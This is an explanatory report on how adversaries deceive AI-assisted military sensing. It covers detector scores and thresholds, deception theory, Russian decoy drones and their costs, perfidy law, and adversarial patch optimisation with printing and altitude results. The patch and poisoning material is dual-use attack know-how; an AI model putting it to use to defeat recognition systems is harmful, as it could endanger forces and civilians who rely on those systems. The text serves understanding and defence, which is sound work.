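# Deception of AI-Assisted Military Sensing: False Targets, False Data and Operator Trust

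## From sensor to operator: where false information can enter

Armed forces use machine learning to find, label and follow objects in data from cameras, thermal imagers and radars. The software sits between the sensor and the operator, who acts on its output. The operator may be an analyst at a desk or a soldier wearing a headset. Armed forces use the software mainly to cope with the volume of data. Yu and Chopra's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from a US Army research centre, describes analysts who have to triage ever larger amounts of data from deployed sensors.

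Deception of AI-assisted sensing is any deliberate act that makes the system report something untrue or fail to report something real. It can involve an inflatable tank, a painted pattern that confuses the software, a forged radio signal or a false symbol on a display. Some armed forces already plan for this systematically. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper sorted "counter-AI" operations into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and advised hitting all three at once. This published doctrine is weaker evidence than a record of use, but it shows that planners treat the whole path from scene to decision as a target.

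### Following one vehicle

Suppose a small drone passes over a truck at the edge of a wood. The sensing chain is the path from the truck to the person who decides what to do about it. Its stages are the scene, sensor, data link, recognition model, combined picture, display and operator.

The chain starts with energy from the truck, which reflects sunlight, gives off engine heat as infrared radiation, and returns radar pulses from its metal body. At this stage, an adversary can change the truck or its surroundings without touching the drone. A net hides the truck, and a disguise makes it look like something harmless, such as a farm vehicle. A decoy, which is a physical object or emitter that imitates a real target, draws attention elsewhere. An adversarial patch is a computed pattern that makes the software miss or mislabel whatever carries it.

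The sensor converts that energy into numbers, which in a camera form a grid of pixels. Each sensor records only part of the spectrum, so a plywood truck may look right to a camera and wrong to a thermal imager. An adversary can blind a sensor with glare or noise, or send a radar false echoes. The drone also has to determine its own position, usually from satellite navigation. Spoofing, which is sending a forged signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, can corrupt that position and put a real truck in the wrong place on the map.

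The data link then carries the images to the ground or, if the drone processes them itself, a short message about what it found. *Performance Evaluation of an Object Detection Model Using Drone Imagery* (Kim and Youn, 2024) mentions a civilian traffic system in which drones send pictures of roads to a server that identifies and tracks the vehicles. An adversary can jam the link so that nothing arrives or, perhaps worse, inject false data after the sensor, in a link, a database or a display. Injected data needs no physical object behind it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which synthetic pictures show HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, at specific locations where there is no launcher or dummy.

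The next stage is the detector, a model that locates objects in sensor data and gives each one a class and a confidence score. An adversary can attack the detector through the image, for example with a patch, or through its training data long before the flight. The second method, called data poisoning, means tampering with the data so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants.

One detection covers one video frame. Tracking software links detections across frames into a track, the estimated position and motion of one contact over time. A contact is something a sensor has reported but nobody has yet identified with confidence. If the detector misses the truck for long enough, the software drops the track. If a similar vehicle passes close by, the software may attach the truck's identity to that vehicle instead. So an adversary may only need to fool the detector at the right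 moment.

Sensor fusion combines the drone's track with other data, such as a radar track of the same truck and a patrol's report, to produce one estimate. This may expose a fake if two sources contradict each other. But every extra source is also another place where false data can enter, and a merged symbol may not show which source it is based on.

The display shows the picture as symbols on a screen or, in an augmented-reality (AR) headset, as marks added to the wearer's own view. Someone with access at this stage can add, move or delete a mark without deceiving any sensor. Finally, the operator decides whether to ignore the truck, look again, report it or fire. That decision depends on the display and on the operator's orders, experience and expectations, and an adversary can try to shape those expectations.

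Each step normally receives only the output of the previous step. The tracker does not receive the pixels and the operator may not see the scores, so a false item that enters early can look just like a true one at later steps. This is a major reason to test the whole chain rather than the detector alone.

### Boxes, classes and scores

Most research on fooling machine vision concerns the detector, and its results are hard to understand without knowing what a score is. An image classifier, a simpler kind of model, gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector has to find and locate an unknown number of objects. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) explains this difference for drones. The drone system in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) outputs a set of rectangles for every frame, each with corner coordinates, a class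 label and a score.

YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, produces all this in one pass through a neural network. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method, the network predicts five numbers for each box: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and one for its confidence that the box contains an object. It also predicts how probable each class is, given that there is an object. The final score is a product:

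score = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. In the field the true box is unknown, so the network estimates the product of the last two factors as a single number. If that number is 0.9 and the probability of "truck" is 0.8, the score for "truck" is 0.72. An adversary can lower the score by reducing either number. If the network still finds an object but the probability of "truck" falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.27.

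Detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects. As *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains, the software discards most of them because they score below a threshold, then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily.

The threshold determines which detections reach the operator. A false alarm is a report of a target that is absent, and a miss is a failure to report one that is present. Kim and Youn state that a high threshold produces few false alarms but many misses, and a low threshold does the reverse. In an invented case with ten vehicles in view, a detector with a threshold of 0.3 reports nine of them and raises six false alarms. At 0.7, it reports six vehicles and raises one false alarm. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, rises from 60% to 86%, while recall,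 the share of real vehicles reported, falls from 90% to 60%.

Which setting is better depends on what each error costs. One way to put this into a number is the F-beta score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β = 2 gives recall more weight, and Kim and Youn associate it with security systems and disaster response. At that setting, the low threshold scores 0.82 and the high threshold 0.64. At β = 0.5, which they choose for spam filters, the high threshold scores 0.79 and the low threshold 0.64.

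An adversary can exploit the threshold by keeping a real target's score below it or pushing a decoy's score above it. A truck that scores anywhere below the threshold is hidden, because the operator's screen doesn't show near misses. An army that responds by lowering its threshold will detect more hidden trucks but also accept more poor decoys as real. Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues (2021) note in *Confidence Score* that when an intrusion detector raises too many false alarms, the person responsible for it learns to ignore it.

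A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its predictions with that score are correct. Wenkel and colleagues warn that the score is not strictly a probability, though many users treat it as one. Calibration also often fails when conditions differ from those in training, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), and wrong detections can then get high scores or correct ones low scores. Developers usually tune score thresholds once, on data that resemble the training set, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this guarantees no particular miss rate in other conditions. A deceiver creates other conditions on purpose, so the score is least reliable when the operator most needs it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has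 no score at all, so even a perfectly calibrated detector does not warn the operator about objects it missed.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Misses and false alarms correspond closely to the two aims in the older literature on military deception. Barton Whaley, an American scholar, divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false. John LeHockey, a Marine Corps officer, describes the scheme in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989). A deceiver can hide a real thing by masking it (camouflage), repackaging it as something else (canvas that makes a tank look like a truck) or dazzling the observer with so much noise that the signal is lost. A deceiver can show a false thing by mimicking a real one, inventing a new one or diverting attention with misleading options. Whaley called diverting attention "decoying", but the rubber tanks that most people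 now call decoys fall under "inventing" in his scheme. He also thought that masking was the most effective way to hide and mimicking the most effective way to show, but this was a hypothesis about human observers and need not hold for a detector.

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, define deception as "deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". In their account, a deceiver has to change what the target believes, then change what the target does, and then benefit from it, but observers often call a deception successful when only the first has happened. In LeHockey's example, General Wavell wanted the Italians in Abyssinia to expect a British attack from the south and move troops there from the north. They believed the attack would come from the south, but they pulled back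 there and sent what troops they could spare to the north, where the real attack was coming.

All three goals appear in a Chinese exercise that Defense One describes. One side's artillery commander filled the range with dummy guns and imitations of the signatures of units and troops. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook them for real, and its guns opened fire, revealing their positions. It lost more than half of its fire units. This second-hand account of one exercise is little evidence of how often such a ruse would work, but it shows how false detections can lead a force to act in ways that expose it to attack.

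Daniel and Herbig also distinguish deceptions by the state of mind the deceiver wants to produce. Misleading deception, their "M-type", makes the target confident in one wrong answer. Their example is the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, which Stalin had felt sure would follow an ultimatum. Ambiguity-increasing deception, the "A-type", leaves the target unsure, so that it waits or spreads its forces thinly. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies threatened invasions from Norway to the Balkans, which helped to keep German troops in both places. The distinction is still in use. Posey and Zesinger, writing in War on the Rocks in 2025, describe the victim of an M-type deception as "very certain and very wrong". According to FAS's *Military Deception*, the US Army expects the ambiguity-increasing kind to delay decisions or paralyse operations.

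Machine sensing can produce either effect. A dummy launcher with a score of 0.95 pushes the operator towards a confident error, while forty doubtful contacts push the operator towards paralysis. Daniel and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and observe that misleading deceptions tend to become confusing ones when the target of the deception hesitates. The deceiver therefore loses little if a deception partly fails, because an operator who has worked out that some contacts are false, but not which, still has to check them all.

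### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to fool a detector depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish three levels:

- White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. Researchers assume it mainly to test a model against the worst case.
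- Grey-box access covers everything in between. The attacker may know the model's family or architecture but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- Black-box access means knowing neither the design nor the weights. The attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and see its answers.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. This applies better to a commercial cloud service than to a military detector, which has no public interface to query. Black-box attacks are still relevant to military detectors because of transferability. As Alhajjar (2022) explains in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an input designed to confuse one model can have a similar effect on another. An attacker can therefore develop the input on a substitute model, though only experiments can show how often it will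 also work on the target.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from its control over it. Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker might be able to change, including the training data, the model itself, its source code and the inputs it receives in use. An army in the field always has some control over the inputs to its opponent's detectors, because it decides what its own vehicles look like. Alhajjar adds that AI is most attractive for areas that the enemy holds or contests, where sending people is riskiest and where the enemy has the most control over the scene.

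### What automation changes

More surveillance can give a deceiver more channels through which to reach the enemy, as LeHockey argued in reply to 1980s critics who thought surveillance had become too good for deception to work. Automated sensing adds channels too, but it also changes how errors spread. Several human analysts looking at the same odd shape will probably not all make the same mistake, but whatever fools one drone in given conditions is likely to fool others running the same model. Adding drones therefore adds coverage without adding independent checks, unless they carry different sensors or models.

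Detectors can also make stranger errors. In a 2020 article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks describes an image classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle after small changes to the picture, and argues that no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to make the same mistake. He says people are largely immune to such tricks, so a person working with the machine can catch them. This is reasonable for computed patterns but not for inflatable tanks, which fooled people long before there were detectors.

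The remedy also requires that the person can see the evidence, which processing on the sensor may remove. Designers move computation onto drones and satellites because communication links cannot carry all the data. Wenkel and colleagues cite figures showing that an hourly picture of the Earth's surface at five-metre detail would take more than 1,000 petabytes a day, so a satellite has to send short descriptions of what it found instead of raw images. Danks worries that such a system may not keep the original image, which a human would need to recognise the attack. An army could insist on models that supply evidence for each report, but Danks thinks this would arguably limit their performance, and in a real engagement there may be no time to look at the evidence.

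## Decoys and disguised vehicles

A decoy has to copy only what the opposing sensor measures. A camera records shape, colour and shadow. A thermal imager records how warm a surface is compared with its surroundings, a radar records the strength, delay and frequency of an echo, and a radio receiver picks up only transmissions. An inflatable howitzer has no barrel that heats up when a crew fires it, so a thermal imager can expose it. If nobody near it uses a radio, an enemy who searches for guns by their crews' radio transmissions will not find it.

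### Copying what the sensor measures

Shape is the easiest feature to copy. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported that Russian troops had put mannequins in trenches. A mannequin has a soldier's outline but no body heat, and it doesn't move, so it should work best against a daylight camera that passes only once. Miller's summary suggests that Russian AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier, which contradicts the headline, where the drones are Ukrainian. The report is evidence that the mannequins exist, but it doesn't show that they have fooled any software.

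Radar can be badly wrong about size. The power of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, σ, and its distance, R:

echo power ∝ σ / R⁴

The radar calculates an object's range, R, from the echo's delay and can then estimate its radar cross-section, σ. This describes how strongly the object reflects the signal back to the radar, which need not match its physical size. A small object that sends most of the energy that hits it straight back can look like a large one.

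The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD), a small jet-powered missile released from an aircraft in flight, uses electronics to look like a larger aircraft on radar. Griessel (2026) reports in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* that it receives the radar's pulses and returns altered copies, which seem to come from a longer object and flicker like an echo from the turning blades of a jet engine. Griessel bases this on a patent for the general technique, because the real design is classified. A camera close enough to see the decoy would still show a small missile. A group of MALDs flying ahead of a raid can make the raid look larger, and a stealth aircraft behind them returns a much weaker echo than the decoys. The first version flew in 1999, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, is now bringing MALD back into production.

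A decoy that has to fool several kinds of sensor must imitate what each of them detects. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in Germany in which a brigade put radio emitters beside inflatable guns and hid its real guns elsewhere. The emitters sent a signal that the brigade knew its opponent was looking for. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* argues from historical examples that deception works best when it combines physical dummies with radio traffic, sound and the behaviour of real troops. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, a unit called Task Force Troy used decoys and broadcasts to hold Iraqi attention on a frontage that would normally need a division.

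The US Army wants to make more use of deception. *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance published in October, warns that persistent observation makes concealment and surprise increasingly difficult. In the same month, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. Uncrewed vehicles could supply the movement that an inflatable gun lacks. These are plans, though, and the Army's practice is uneven. Turner Shaw, writing in Small Wars Journal (2026), describes a brigade that built a convincing false command post from physical decoys and emitters during an exercise, but points out that Army doctrine on deception stops at brigade level, with no equivalent for squads, platoons and companies.

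### Russia's decoy drones

The largest body of evidence on decoys comes from the air war over Ukraine. Russia sends armed Shahed drones, which it also calls Gerans, alongside two cheaper types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both cheaper types carry a Luneburg lens, a sphere that focuses incoming radar waves on its far side, where a reflecting surface sends them back toward the radar. According to Ukrainian News, the Parodiya looks like the much larger Shahed on a radar screen. Because it flies, it also moves more like a real threat than any dummy on the ground does. A camera at close range may reveal the difference, but by then the defender has often sent an interceptor.

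The decoys are meant to use up interceptors and open corridors for the armed drones. Ukrainian News, citing Air Force data reported by another outlet, said they were far less effective than Moscow could have hoped. The Ukrainian Air Force has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that 50% of the drones Russia launches at Ukraine are decoys. That was right for early 2025, when the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, described "a 50-50 situation" (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*), but most later figures are lower. Ihnat puts the share at 40% in an October 2025 Ukrinform report that Maurin links to, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. For December 2025, Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type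 UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 launched, which also leaves 40% for decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, got 38% from the same total, which it took from Air Force reports, so the two figures aren't independent. Its figure for April 2026 was 35%.

Decoys also make interception rates hard to interpret. In December 2025 Ukraine failed to intercept 987 drones, and the foundation reports a success rate of 81%. If all 987 were armed, Ukraine stopped only 68% of the armed drones. The true rate for armed drones could be much higher, depending on how many of the 987 were foam decoys.

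Ihnat warned in the Ukrinform report that the decoys can carry explosives, although Maurin calls them unarmed. LB.ua (2026) describes the Gerbera as mainly a decoy that can also scout, locate electronic-warfare equipment and attack with a warhead of up to 2.5 kg. *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ukrainian specialists found the wreck of a Gerbera that had apparently carried a smaller attack or reconnaissance drone. A defender who correctly identifies a Gerbera therefore can't assume it is harmless.

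Russia's move to jet-powered drones is changing what a decoy has to imitate. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies roughly three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2, according to Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, so a slow foam decoy cannot pass for one on a radar that measures speed. In the week of 22–28 November 2026, 1,126 of about 1,960 drones were jets, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), so decoys and propeller-driven Shaheds together made up only about 43%. Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the rest, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through. Speed seems to have served Russia better than imitation that week, although this comparison somewhat understates the value of decoys, which serve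 their purpose when they draw fire.

### What a mixed raid costs the defender

Maurin proposes two tests of whether a decoy pays: whether the adversary spends more on engaging it than the deceiver spent on making it, and whether it buys freedom of action. The first can be worked out for a real raid. On the night of 9 July 2025 Russia launched 728 drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (2025). Ihnat said that only a little over 300 were Shaheds, in *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025). The example below rests on these assumptions:

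- The raid has 300 armed drones and 428 decoys.
- An armed drone costs an assumed $35,000, and a decoy costs $10,000, the top of the range that Maurin gives.
- The defender uses one interceptor per contact, and it always hits.
- The interceptor is either a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin prices at $2,500, or a missile at an assumed $500,000. Maurin puts Western missiles at several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

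On these figures the raid costs Russia about $14.8 million.

| Defender's choice | Interceptor drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Engage all 728 contacts | $1.82 million | $364 million |
| Part of that spent on decoys | $1.07 million | $214 million |
| Recognise half the decoys and engage the other 514 contacts | $1.29 million | $257 million |
| Saving from recognition | $0.54 million | $107 million |

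Whether decoys bankrupt the defender depends almost entirely on which weapons the defender uses to shoot them down. A defender using missiles spends about 25 times what the raid cost, while one using interceptor drones spends about an eighth of the raid's cost. In the second case, each $10,000 decoy uses up a $2,500 Sting interceptor, so the decoy loses money by Maurin's first test.

Recognition also brings a risk that the table leaves out. Suppose the method that picks out half the decoys also dismisses 2% of the armed drones. Six Shaheds then arrive unopposed. On money alone, a defender should engage a contact when

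p × D > c

where p is the probability that it is armed, D is the damage it would do and c is the price of the interceptor. If D is $1 million, a Sting is worth sending whenever p is above 0.25%, and a missile only when p is above 50%. A defender with plenty of Stings would have to be almost certain that a contact was a decoy before ignoring it. A defender with only missiles shouldn't fire at an unidentified contact from this raid at all, because just 41% of them are armed. That conclusion changes if the drone is heading for something worth $20 million, and the formula puts no price on lives.

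The supply of interceptors may be a tighter limit than money. Suppose a town has 50 interceptors ready and 72 contacts approaching, 30 of them armed. If the defenders cannot tell the contacts apart and pick targets at random, about nine armed drones get through on average. If they can rule out 21 of the 42 decoys, they have 51 contacts left for 50 interceptors, and fewer than one armed drone gets through on average. In this case, recognizing decoys is worth far more than the saving on Stings suggests.

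The figures in the cheap column also apply only if the interceptor can catch its target. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026, but that Russia then raised its use of jets from around 350 in June to 1,500 in July. Robert Tollast's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, published by RUSI in November, says that the jets have outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. For jets, the real cost lies between the two columns until Ukraine has enough faster interceptors.

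### Can software learn to recognise decoys?

None of these figures shows that a decoy has fooled a recognition model. Maurin, who worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. But Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The reaction Maurin did observe, to a fake radio call at Kotlyne, was human. Maurin also founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. The idea is older than Maurin's proposal, as *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), compiled for a US defence information centre, already listed options for defeating automatic target recognition, though it did not present them as trial results.

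Maurin also gives the main argument against relying on decoys in this way. A new signature may work on first exposure, but a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known decoy as fake. Ukraine is well placed to collect such examples. Wreckage can confirm that a contact was a decoy, and engineers can then match the wreckage to the recorded track and retrain the model. In a month like December 2025, when some 2,000 decoys were launched, matching only some of them would still produce a lot of training data.

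However, a model can only learn from differences that the sensor records. If a lens makes a Parodiya's echo as strong as a Shahed's, the model can't use echo strength to tell them apart and needs another cue, such as the drone's outline in a camera or the way its speed varies. How much a cue helps depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common it is among decoys as among armed drones. In the July raid, the odds that a given contact was armed were 300 to 428, or 0.70. A cue with a ratio of ten cuts those odds to 0.07, a probability of about 6.5%. Under the assumptions above, that is low enough to hold back a $500,000 missile, but holding back a Sting would take a ratio of about 280.

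Once a model treats everything that looks like a Gerbera as harmless, Russia has a good reason to put warheads in Gerberas, and it already has a version that can carry one. Russia has also fitted mock-up air-to-air missiles to real Shaheds to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and draw interceptors, according to an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. This bluff works only because some Shaheds have carried the real missile. Maurin expects even a failed decoy to take up some analyst attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it, but also treats this as a hypothesis.

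### Disguise as civilian traffic

Disguise, unlike a decoy, makes a real threat look harmless. In June 2024 a Houthi drone boat hit the bulk carrier *Tutor* in the Red Sea. Maritime security reports at the time described a small craft that resembled a fishing boat, with two dummies in place of a crew. One sailor died and the ship later sank.

A detector that labels the craft "fishing boat" may well be right, because the attackers may have converted a real one. The error is to conclude that a fishing boat is no threat, and a sharper image or a better-trained detector does little to correct it. A thermal imager might show that the two figures on deck are cold. Otherwise the best evidence is the boat's behaviour, such as staying on a collision course after a ship turns away.

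### Ruses, perfidy and the people who bear the risk

The law of armed conflict permits most of the deceptions described so far. Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading the adversary to trust that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. Examples in the article include pretending to be a civilian and pretending to surrender.

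A dummy tank is lawful because it is meant to draw an attack, not to make the enemy hold fire out of respect for the law. A gunman who poses as a fisherman to get close is relying on that restraint. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own military law also punishes perfidy. Prosecutors brought that charge over the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, in which two men in a small boat reportedly waved to the crew before detonating their explosives and killing 17 sailors.

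Many cases are less clear. Soldiers who disguise an army lorry as a farm vehicle to get it past a drone are feigning civilian protection, but if they only want to reach the next village, the disguise may lead to no deaths. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from ordinary-looking lorries deep inside Russia to destroy bombers on their airfields, but Article 37, read literally, covers harm to people, not aircraft. The attack on the *Tutor* also fits the article awkwardly, because the ship's crew were civilians rather than an adversary force, and attacking a civilian merchant ship is unlawful with or without a disguise. It is also unsettled whether fooling only a classifier can count as perfidy, since the drafters had human trust in mind.

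The reason for the rule is clearer than its limits. Each attack from a fishing boat makes real fishing boats look more dangerous, and even a low error rate can then mean that most of the boats flagged as threats are innocent. Suppose 1,000 small boats work near a shipping lane and one of them is a drone boat. If a warning system flags the drone boat 95% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, it will flag about 21 boats on average, of which about 20 belong to fishermen. A flagged boat therefore has less than a 5% chance of being the attacker.

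In July 2012 a security team on the US Navy supply ship *Rappahannock* fired on a small boat approaching it off Dubai, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy said the boat had ignored repeated warnings, while survivors said they had received none. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions tells forces to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and to do everything feasible to verify a target before they attack. A lookout will find that presumption hard to keep with a minute to decide and the knowledge that the last drone boat looked just like the one approaching.

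## Patterns designed to mislead image recognition

An adversarial patch is a pattern that misleads image-recognition software by affecting the calculation that turns pixels into a score. Unlike a decoy or disguise, it doesn't have to resemble anything else. It usually looks to people like a blotchy, colourful poster, and they can still easily recognise a truck with one on its roof.

### Why a small change can move a score

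A detector is a long calculation whose inputs are pixel values. Someone who has the model can compute, for any picture, how much the score would rise or fall if one pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers call this rate the pixel's gradient. For small changes, the effects roughly add up:

change in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ is the gradient of the first pixel, δ₁ is the change to that pixel, and n is the number of pixels.

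In an invented example, a picture has 10,000 pixels, the score has a gradient of size 0.001 for each pixel, and no pixel may change by more than 2% of the full brightness range. Changing one pixel can then move the score by only 0.00002. But an attacker who knows the sign of every gradient can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by 0.2 in total. A truck's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.002. Knowledge of the model therefore makes the change a hundred times as effective, although both altered pictures would look almost the same as the original to a person.

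An army can't usually reach into an enemy's camera to alter pixels. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, that an intruder who could do this could also launch more destructive attacks. A patch avoids the problem by confining the change to a surface the attacker controls, but the pixels there can change by any amount. A patch on part of a vehicle can affect the score for the whole vehicle, because the network processes each part of a picture together with its surroundings.

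### One pattern for many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which means choosing the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views. In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern P that minimises

E over t in T [ S( f( A(x, P, t) ) ) ] + λR(P)

- t is one viewing condition, such as a particular distance, angle and light, and T is the range of conditions the attacker expects.
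- A(x, P, t) is a simulated photograph of the scene x with the pattern on the target, as a camera would record it under condition t.
- f is the detector, and S is the score it gives the target.
- E is the average over all the conditions in T.
- R(P) is a penalty for patterns that nobody could make, for example because they use unprintable colours, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

An attacker who wants a false alarm instead of a miss would maximise the score.

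Because this objective uses an average, a pattern can do well on it and still fail badly in some conditions, as Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-PGA*, a study of camouflage for cars. Suppose a pattern cuts a truck's score to 0.1 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the tenth. The average is only 0.18, but a drone that circles the truck will find it. Lou and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the conditions in which the pattern does worst.

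A pattern made to work across many vehicles and views is also weaker than one made for a single view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference in simulation on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With a separate pattern computed for each of 24 views, all 24 attacks succeeded, and the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of the same views, and the model lost only 6.5% of the pixels outside the pattern. The first result requires an attacker to know exactly where the enemy's camera will be, so it is an upper limit and not a realistic attack. Pictures of spectacular failures in research papers can therefore mislead if the pattern was made for that particular picture.

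### From the computed pattern to the printed one

Printing is the first obstacle, since a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, but this limit seems to matter less than it first appears. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the results were on average 46% less vivid than the originals. They expected a pattern limited to printable colours to be weaker, but the restriction made the attack stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation models and weaker on two of four detectors. They tested whether the number of colours or their vividness explained these effects and found support for neither.

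Size and altitude are harder to overcome. A pattern has to fit on a flat panel, and the camera has to resolve it. A roof 1.5 metres wide spans 30 pixels when each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, 15 pixels from twice the height, and five in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. Fine detail then blurs into flat colour. Shrestha and colleagues ran simulated tests of a pattern against a segmentation model they had used to compute it. In near-vertical views, the success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres.

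Success on that model also fell from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it looked from more than 60 degrees off the vertical, partly because the pattern was computed for near-vertical views. Time of day mattered less, with success between 11% and 17%. Lighting had a much larger effect in the car trials by Lou and colleagues, who covered a 1:24 scale model car in printed camouflage. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall into a score where 1 is perfect. One rival camouflage cut it to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light.

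The last obstacle is that the attacker may not have the enemy's model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much this matters, using a classifier of small everyday photographs that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to build a substitute model, still cut it to 18%. However, both attacks altered whole pictures digitally, without printing a pattern and photographing it.

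Patterns transferred less reliably between models in the simulated car tests. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage against YOLOv3, an older detector, and cut its average precision from 0.53 to 0.02. Five other conventional detectors scored between 0.02 and 0.25 against the same camouflage. But two large foundation models held up better, with average precision falling from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. Newer models may therefore give an army some protection, at least until an attacker obtains a similar model and computes a pattern against it.

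### The decal study of September 2026

Most studies of patches report how often a detector fails with the patch in place. This number mixes the effect of the pattern with the effect of covering part of the vehicle with anything at all. Shrestha and colleagues separated the two by giving each patch a control, an ordinary printed design of the same size in the same place:

net effect = failure rate with the computed pattern − failure rate with the control

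They counted only vehicles that the model had found in the clean picture. Their main test used 2,534 simulated aerial views of three vehicles that were not used to compute the patterns. It covered eleven models: six ordinary segmentation models, four detectors, and CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. They ran CLIPSeg with three prompts, which made thirteen test conditions. With one prompt it found no vehicles even in clean pictures, so only twelve conditions produced a result. The table shows results for the four detectors and four of the others, all with the pattern in printable colours. Net figures are calculated from unrounded rates.

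| Model | Fails with pattern | Fails with control | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (detector, known to attacker) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation, known to attacker) | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
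| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |

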